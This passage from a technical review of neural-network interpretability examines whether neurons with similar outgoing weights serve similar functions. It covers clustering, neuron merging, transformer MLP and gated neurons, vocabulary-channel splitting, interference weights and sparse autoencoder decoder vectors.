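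Watanabe and colleagues also applied the method to a network that predicted 18 statistics about Japanese municipalities, such as the numbers of births and unemployed people, from 24 others. One pathway through the hidden layers connected to only a few related inputs and outputs. It predicted the numbers of single, nuclear-family and elderly households from the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives. The grouping is plausible, but the researchers had no independent test of it, and the correlation between modularity and error was only −0.03 for these networks.

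A follow-up study, *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, contains a clearer case of neurons with similar roles but different inputs. Watanabe (2018) clustered hidden neurons by their correlations with all the inputs and outputs. One network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from their prices over the previous 36 months. Its three main clusters had similar correlations with the predicted prices, but one correlated mostly with prices 1, 12, 24 and 36 months earlier, another with prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third equally with prices in nearly all months.

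The result resembles the case where two neurons detect different things but have parallel outgoing weights. But it is not direct evidence about outgoing weights, because a neuron can correlate with an output it does not affect. Even a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero would correlate with a prediction if other neurons carried the same information.

### Dividing a whole network by connection strength

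*Clusterability in Neural Networks* groups neurons by how strongly they are connected rather than by how similar they are. It treats the entire network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the absolute weight between two neurons is the strength of their link. A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to the rest of the network, so it can include neurons from several layers.

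The researchers measured the quality of a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut, where a lower value is better. To calculate it, they divided the total strength of the links leaving each cluster by the sum of its members' total link strengths, then added up these fractions. Suppose four hidden neurons connect to two outputs. Neurons 1 and 2 have weights of 1 to output 1 and 0.1 to output 2, and neurons 3 and 4 have the reverse. Grouping each output with its two strongly connected neurons gives an n-cut of 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18.

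In this example, neurons with similar outgoing weights end up in the same cluster, but this doesn't always happen. Two neurons that connect equally to every part of the network have an outgoing similarity of 1, but their outgoing weights don't favor any particular cluster. Neurons with opposite outgoing weights can also easily end up in the same cluster, because the links have no signs.

Any network with unequal weights can appear to have clusters by chance, so the researchers compared each network's n-cut with those of copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, the baseline described earlier. Shuffling also evens out differences in neurons' total connection strength, so the comparison may partly detect those differences.

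For ten clusters, they trained digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, removed 90% of the weights, and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leaves it:

| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 71% | 74% |
| With dropout | 67% | 74% |

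All ten networks in each group had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, so the structure is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak, since about two thirds of the link strength runs between clusters. When the researchers looked for two clusters instead of ten, none of the networks differed significantly from its shuffled copies. Lange and colleagues suggest that the near-copies they found may also explain why dropout makes weights easier to cluster.

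Clusterability also depends on the task. In one version of the digit problem, each image contained two different digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In another, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to recognise it. Networks trained on the first version, which had to process the halves separately, were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on the second. This supports the idea that training gives unrelated computations separate connections when the task allows it, but the clustering used both incoming and outgoing weights, so the result does not isolate the role of either.

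### Merging neurons to test replaceability

Compression experiments have a clearer measure of success, because one can merge the neurons in each group and check the network's accuracy. In *Neuron Merging*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) used standard criteria, such as small weights, to choose which neurons to remove from ReLU networks. They then matched each removed neuron with the remaining neuron whose incoming weights were most similar to its own by cosine similarity, rescaled the removed neuron's outgoing weights, and added them to its partner's.

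They tested this on a network that classifies pictures of clothing, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Removing the 80% of neurons with the smallest weights reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 66.8%, and adding their outgoing weights to those of similar neurons raised it to 80.0%. The method uses the earlier merging rule, so it preserves the removed neurons' outgoing weights without comparing them.

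Kuniya and Ohkubo grouped neurons in sigmoid networks either by their incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, or by their activities on 10,000 training images. They then replaced each group with one neuron, using one of two methods. The simpler method averages the group's incoming weights. The other fits new incoming weights so that the replacement's activity is close to a weighted average of the group's activities. It applies the inverse of the sigmoid to that average, which turns the fitting into ordinary linear regression.

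They tested all four combinations on ten digit classifiers, without further training. Their text describes three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, but their table of settings lists only two. Grouping by weights and then fitting the replacement to activities gave the highest average accuracy. When few neurons remained, grouping by weights was also better than grouping by activities. The differences were smaller for pictures of clothing, but the trend was the same.

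Grouping neurons by their activations worked much worse with random inputs than with real images, which confirms that activation similarity depends heavily on the choice of data. Random inputs were still useful for fitting the replacements.

It may seem odd that weights identify mergeable neurons better than activities do, since two neurons with equal activities are always mergeable. The way the method builds the replacement suggests one reason. Suppose neurons i and j have outgoing vectors of equal length, and the replacement computes the average of their activities exactly. Its outgoing vector is w_i + w_j, so the error in the next layer's pre-activations is

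h_i w_i + h_j w_j − ½(h_i + h_j)(w_i + w_j) = ½(h_i − h_j)(w_i − w_j)

The error is small if either the activities or the outgoing vectors are similar. For example, if the activities differ by 0.4 and the outgoing vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5, the error has length 0.1. Keeping neuron i and deleting neuron j, as in the earlier merging rule, would give an error of 0.4 times the length of w_j, whatever its direction. Outgoing similarity therefore helps when the replacement is an average, even if the neurons detect unrelated features. The incoming weights matter too, because a single sigmoid neuron can compute the average accurately only if the two neurons respond in similar ways.

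This makes the claim that outgoing weights help with grouping plausible, but the published experiments do not test it. Kuniya and Ohkubo base the claim on preliminary runs, for which they give no figures. They mainly compare grouping by all the weights with grouping by activities, so the incoming weights might account for the whole advantage. A fairer test would group the same neurons by incoming weights alone, by outgoing weights alone and by both, then merge each set of groups in the same way.

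### Which meaning of similarity each study tested

The studies use "similar" and "cluster" to mean different things, so their results are not interchangeable. The table compares the studies with the three meanings of functional similarity: responding to the same inputs, having the same effect, and being replaceable.

| Study | Meaning tested | Role of outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Same inputs and same effect, separately | Separate measure in the last hidden layer, but averaged with other layers in the results |
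| Watanabe and colleagues | Same sources and targets, together | Combined with incoming weights |
| Watanabe | Similar correlations with inputs and outputs | Not used for grouping |
| *Clusterability in Neural Networks* | None of the three; it measures strength of connection | Combined with all other weights, without signs |
| Kim and colleagues | Replaceability | Transferred to the remaining neurons, not compared |
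| Kuniya and Ohkubo | Replaceability | Combined with incoming weights and bias |

None of these studies chose pairs of neurons by the similarity of their outgoing weights alone and then checked independently whether the neurons in each pair detect related features. That check requires a description of what each neuron detects, which is hard to get for a digit classifier whose neurons respond to indistinct patches of ink.

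## Neurons in language models

Language models make that check more practical because their inputs and outputs are both text. We can read the passages that activate a neuron and list the tokens whose logits it raises. Comparing outgoing vectors is more complicated because an MLP neuron in a transformer adds its vector to the residual stream, so its targets are all the later neurons, attention heads and logits that read from the stream.

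### Three ways to compare what neurons write

Suppose a later component reads the stream through a weight matrix R. When neuron i has an activity of 1, the component receives Rw_i from it. Two neurons therefore affect this component in similar ways if Rw_i and Rw_j point in similar directions. To cover many components at once, we can add up the dot products, giving component r an importance of m_r:

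w_iᵀQw_j, where Q = Σ_r m_r R_rᵀR_r

Dividing this by the square roots of w_iᵀQw_i and w_jᵀQw_j gives a cosine. It is the Jacobian form from earlier without the gates.

The raw cosine sets Q to the identity matrix, as if later layers read every direction equally. Projecting the vectors to the vocabulary sets Q to UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix, which maps the residual stream to the logits. A reader-weighted cosine also includes the later neurons and attention heads.

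These choices can give very different scores. For example, a stream might have two coordinates, with one neuron writing (1, 1) and another writing (1, −1). The vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in U are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1). One later attention head reads only the second coordinate, with a weight of 1.

| Comparison | Score | Data needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0 | None | Which directions later layers read |
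| Vocabulary cosine | 0.99 | None | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Reader-weighted cosine | 0.33 | Inputs, to set the importance of each reader | Gates and other nonlinear steps |

The score of 0.33 gives the head and the logits equal importance. The head alone would give −1.

The last two scores do not depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream. If an invertible matrix M changes every outgoing vector w to Mw and every reader's matrix R to RM⁻¹, the product Rw stays the same. The raw cosine generally changes unless M is a rotation. The vocabulary cosine describes only the direct path to the logits, so it is most suitable for late layers.

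Some neurons have effects that a list of promoted tokens would not show. An attention head divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens it can see, and often gives nearly all of it to the first token. In a median head of GPT-2 medium, the first token's output is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for neurons that control this behavior. It scored each neuron by w · (W_Qᵀk), where w is the neuron's outgoing weight vector, W_Q is the matrix the head applies to the current token, and k is the first token's vector, which the head compares with the result. When the researchers removed a high-scoring layer 4 neuron's contribution to a head in layer 5, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew. Two neurons with high scores for the same head both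 increase its attention to the first token, even if their raw cosine is low.

### Normalisation and neurons that change confidence

Most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains can change the cosine between two outgoing vectors in the same way as unequal target scales. Each layer has its own gains, so it is best to multiply them into that layer's reading weights before calculating Q.

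The division also makes a neuron's effect depend on what is already in the stream. If x is the stream after subtracting the mean, adding a small vector in the direction of x changes x's length but not its direction, and normalisation removes the change. Only the part of w at right angles to x affects the next component that reads the stream, and its effect is smaller when x is long.

A neuron can change the model's confidence through this division. Suppose the final stream gives two tokens logits of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A neuron then adds a vector as long as the stream itself, at right angles to both the stream and every direction the unembedding maps to logits. This makes the stream √2 times as long, so normalisation divides the logits by √2, and the first token's probability falls to 0.80 while the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

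The GPT-2 study found a neuron of this kind in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had one of the largest weight norms in the model but the smallest variation in its direct effects on the logits. Fixing its activity at high values increased the normalisation scale and made the predictions less certain. A neuron in the previous layer had the opposite effect, and the cosine between their outgoing vectors was −0.886. Cosines between random vectors in the model's 1,024-dimensional residual stream have a standard deviation of only 0.03.

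Here the raw cosine identifies a pair that the vocabulary cosine could easily miss, because both neurons act mainly through the scale. The ratio of a vector's length after projection to its original length shows how much of the vector the vocabulary comparison captures. The researchers also found that higher activity in the first neuron sometimes reduced uncertainty, so its role may be more complicated than the intervention suggests.

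### Neurons that add or subtract the same vector

ReLU neurons can only add their outgoing vectors. The GELU neurons of GPT-2 behave almost the same way, since their negative activities are small. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two incoming vectors. With the Swish function, Swish(a) = aσ(a), the activity is

h = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

If w_gate · x is 3 and w_in · x is 2, the activity is 5.7. If w_in · x is −2 instead, the activity is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its outgoing vector from the stream.

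*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. So, as with tanh neurons, only the absolute value of the cosine between two neurons' outgoing vectors is meaningful. We can recover a meaningful sign by multiplying this cosine by the cosine between their w_in vectors, since reversing the signs for one neuron changes the sign of both cosines.

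When a neuron's activity can be positive or negative, its outgoing vector can also serve two purposes. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe a neuron in Gemma 2 whose activity is positive on technical text about negation and polarity, such as code that compares numbers. There it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", its activity is negative, and subtracting the same vector promotes "wasn't", "didn't" and "until". The cosine between this neuron's outgoing vector and another neuron's cannot show which of these purposes they share.

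### How a neuron's writing relates to its reading

In a transformer, we can compare a neuron's outgoing vector with its own incoming vectors because they are all directions in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze did this for 12 models with gated neurons, which have two incoming vectors. They call a neuron an input manipulator if its outgoing vector has a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with either incoming vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons and 50% of those in layers 7 to 11 were input manipulators. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the incoming vector w_in and the outgoing vector w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Early-middle neurons therefore tend to strengthen the residual stream's component along w_in, and neurons in the last layers tend to weaken it.

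Outgoing similarity may be linked to what neurons detect, through the cosine between a neuron's incoming weights, w_in, and its outgoing weights, w_out. Suppose two neurons have identical outgoing vectors, and this cosine is s for both. Each w_in then has a part along the shared outgoing direction and a remainder at right angles to it. If the remainders are unrelated, the two w_in vectors have a cosine of s². If the remainders point in opposite directions, the cosine is at its minimum, 2s² − 1.

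| Cosine between w_in and w_out (s) | Cosine between the two w_in vectors, unrelated remainders | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The link is therefore weak for a typical input manipulator, even when the outgoing vectors match perfectly. Also, more than 80% of the input manipulators in Llama-3.2-3B have outgoing vectors that are close to w_in but not to w_gate, so these vectors suggest what w_in reads but provide little information about when the gate opens.

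The conditions under which neurons promote a word can vary widely. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that promotes "well" when the residual stream already represents "well", for example after "Oh". Another promotes "these" when "these" is absent and words like "today" or "nowadays" are likely, perhaps because of the phrase "these days". Two neurons could thus promote the same word under nearly opposite conditions. The researchers chose these examples from the last few layers because they are easier to interpret, so the examples don't show how common such neurons are.

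The GPT-2 study, however, provides some evidence for comparing neurons by absolute cosine. It found groups of late neurons that affect the same tokens, some by promoting them and others by suppressing them. One neuron lowers the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Such suppression neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that several imperfect detectors combine to better estimate whether a year comes next. If so, neurons with opposite outgoing vectors can respond to related contexts, and the absolute cosine would group them correctly.

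### Neurons with several roles

Polysemantic neurons weaken all of these comparisons. Suppose a neuron responds to both recipes and legal texts. Training on recipes pushes its single outgoing vector toward u, which promotes cooking words, and training on legal texts pushes it toward v, which promotes legal words. Under plain weight decay, the vector at convergence is an average over inputs, so it is the sum of a recipe part and a legal part. If the two parts are equally strong, the vector is proportional to u + v.

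If cooking neurons have outgoing weights u and legal neurons have outgoing weights v, where u and v are orthogonal vectors of length 1, then a neuron with outgoing weights u + v resembles both kinds. The sum has a length of √2 and a dot product of 1 with each vector, so its cosine with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71, although the cosine between u and v is 0.

The score falls further as the number of roles grows. If a neuron has k equally strong, orthogonal roles, its cosine with a neuron that has just one of them is 1/√k. If two neurons each have k such roles and share one, their cosine is 1/k.

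| Roles per polysemantic neuron | Against a neuron with one of the roles | Against another polysemantic neuron that shares one role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A cosine of 0.10 between two neurons' outgoing weights is too low to stand out among the millions of pairs in a layer of GPT-2. Even a cosine of 0.50 is ambiguous, because the neurons could share one of their two roles, or each could have a single role with moderately similar effects. When a neuron's roles differ in strength, its cosine is higher with the stronger one. For example, if u and v are orthogonal vectors of equal length that represent two roles, 3u + v has a cosine of 0.95 with u but only 0.32 with v. Neurons with weights u + v and u − v have a cosine of 0 even though both act on the same two sets of words, because their agreement on u cancels their opposition on v.

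Comparing neurons by activity may reveal relations that are hard to see in their weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found many neurons that looked like duplicates based on their activity, including 105 that responded to the token at the beginning of a text, but a comparison of weights found very few literal duplicates. The paper suggests that these neurons may respond to the same common features but different rare ones, or may be separate estimates of one feature with independent errors. If the first explanation is right, their outgoing vectors contain a shared part and several unshared parts, as in the table.

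This problem may affect a growing share of neurons in larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between independently trained models by the correlation of their activities. The number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Some neurons therefore have clear roles at every model size studied, but outgoing similarity will probably be harder to interpret for most other neurons.

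### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

One way to handle polysemantic neurons is to divide each weight vector into separate roles before comparing it with others. ROTATE, a method developed by Avrahamy and colleagues, makes this division using only a model's weights. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. If a neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens and barely affects the rest, its projection to the vocabulary has a high kurtosis. In one language model, this kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

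ROTATE splits a weight vector w as follows:

1. Search for a vector v of the same length that has a high kurtosis in the vocabulary but is still similar to w. The search minimises 1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis), where λ balances the two aims.
2. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and exclude the tokens with its most extreme logits from later searches.
3. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

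Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each channel of a gate vector, a language model wrote a description, along with 40 passages that matched it and 40 that did not. The matching passages activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the layer. The figures were 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

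To test outgoing vectors, the model was prompted to put a vector into words, then prompted again after one channel was removed from the vector. The share of words belonging to that channel fell by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that share by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. This is good evidence that an outgoing vector contains separable roles. It is less direct evidence about ordinary text, because the prompt makes the model decode the vector in isolation.

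For a sample of gate vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 tokens of the original vector's projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The researchers conclude that channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection hides. This result needs more caution because unrelated tokens would also have a median rank near the middle of the list, although a mixture of strongly promoted and strongly suppressed tokens could too.

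If a method could split u + v into u and v, comparing channels would raise the match with a cooking neuron from 0.71 to 1. However, with 50 channels per neuron, each pair of neurons has 2,500 comparisons, so a high score by chance is more likely. The search also favours high kurtosis for every neuron, so unrelated neurons might end up with similar channels. Running the same procedure on random vectors would show how often this happens. ROTATE cannot separate roles that have little to do with the vocabulary, such as changing the model's confidence.

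### Interference weights

Even a neuron or feature with a single role has outgoing effects that serve no purpose. Suppose a neuron's outgoing vector matches the unembedding direction of the token it should promote. Any other token whose unembedding vector is equally long and has a cosine of 0.2 with this one receives a fifth of the boost. Such overlaps are unavoidable in a model with thousands of tokens and only 256 dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls the resulting connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

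The researchers measured two properties of each direct weight in their one-layer transformer. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness. If a is the list of a weight's contributions to the logits and p contains the predicted probabilities, the effectiveness is

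½ E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p is the variance over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For a weight of size g that connects a source with activity h to the logit of token k, this becomes

½ g² E[h² p_k(1 − p_k)]

A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. If the source has an activity of 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.045, 10,000 times as much. This explains why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" was only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

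The weights from "IN" vary much less in size than in effectiveness. Their median size was about a third of the maximum, while their median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Large weights are sometimes useful, as with one feature that responds to Chinese text and had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. But another feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, and its largest weights were to tokens in Arabic script.

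A cosine over all the direct weights counts each weight according to its size. Suppose two features both have weights of 3 to the same ten tokens, and unrelated weights of 1 or −1 to the other 4,086. The useful weights match perfectly, but the cosine is only about 90/4,176, or 0.02. Cosines between random vectors in a 256-dimensional stream have a standard deviation of 0.06, so this match would be indistinguishable from chance. The raw cosine has the same problem, because an outgoing vector determines both the useful weights and the interference weights.

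Leaving out ineffective weights should help when comparing neurons. Removing the least effective 85% raised the model's loss by only 0.07 nats, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness from helpful weights, and 13.6% provide 99%. A similarity score that uses only a small share of the weights could cover most of the useful connections, but choosing those weights requires data.

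Two details from the same model affect the choice of score. One feature is active mainly on newlines, but its direct weight from the newline token is only weakly positive. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. These weights are among its most helpful because they stop attention input from activating the feature on those tokens. A transform that keeps only positive weights would discard them. The feature also has large direct weights from token positions, but input from attention almost exactly cancels them. Two sources can therefore look important to a target on one path even though their total effect is small.

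The model has only 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. Larger models also have overlapping directions, but the researchers could measure the harm from the overlap here only because the model was small.

### Decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are another way to obtain units with fewer roles. Each feature k has an encoder vector e_k, which detects it, and a decoder vector d_k, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction in proportion to the feature's activity. The encoder vector therefore corresponds to a neuron's incoming weights, and the decoder vector to its outgoing weights.

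A feature's encoder and decoder vectors in an autoencoder need not be similar, because the encoder vector has to detect that feature while ignoring others. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. To detect the first without responding to the second, an encoder can use (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). To detect the second without responding to the first, it can use (0, 1). These encoder vectors have a cosine of −0.6, so features with similar decoder vectors can require very different encoder vectors.

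*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ substantially in practice. In an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model, the median cosine between a feature's two vectors was 0.5, excluding very rare features.

About 60% of the features were very rare, active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare features, 97.5% had almost the same encoder vector, with a cosine above 0.95 to the group's average. On one input, 95% of the rare features were active together. Their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions, so comparing decoder vectors would have missed this group.

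A commenter on the replication suggested that these features were gradually becoming inactive. The penalty on activity pushes their encoder vectors towards whichever direction keeps them inactive most often, while their decoder vectors are constrained only by the need not to disturb the reconstruction. This would explain why only the encoder vectors are similar, but it remains a hypothesis. Removing the rare features lowered the autoencoder's score for preserving the language model's performance only from 92% to 91%. It makes sense to exclude such features before comparing decoder vectors.

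Another commenter measured the cosines between the decoder vectors of the more frequent features. The cosines had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, compared with a variance of 0.0005 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. A typical cosine was thus about 0.045 in magnitude, rather than 0.022. The decoder vectors were more alike than random ones, but most pairs were still nearly orthogonal. The difference persisted when the commenter excluded features that depended on only a few neurons.

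These decoder vectors describe neuron activities, which the layer's outgoing weight matrix W then multiplies. W maps the 2,048 neurons to a stream with 512 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activity space have no effect on the rest of the model. Two decoder vectors can be orthogonal and still have identical effects if their difference lies in those dimensions. The cosine between Wd_k and Wd_l is therefore a better measure of outgoing similarity than the cosine between d_k and d_l.

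Autoencoders trained directly on the residual stream do not need this extra step. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes an attempt to group their features by the cosine between decoder vectors. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else as noise. In GPT-2 small, one cluster contained 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another contained features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday". These related features have similar decoder vectors, but activation similarity could miss the relationship because a token is rarely both "northern" and "southern".

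A third cluster concerned cooking, although automatic labels described two of its eleven features as detectors of punctuation or special characters. The researchers argue that labelling the whole cluster gives a better description. That may be true, but a shared label could also hide members that respond only to punctuation in recipes. Testing the label on each feature separately would distinguish these possibilities.

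In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, the algorithm labelled more than 90% of features as noise, meaning that they joined no cluster. In GPT-2 small, it grouped at most about 35% of the features in any layer. The researchers judged selected clusters by inspection and did not report what fraction of all clusters were meaningful. Their examples show that decoder vectors can reveal related features without activation data, but not how likely two features with similar decoder vectors are to be related.
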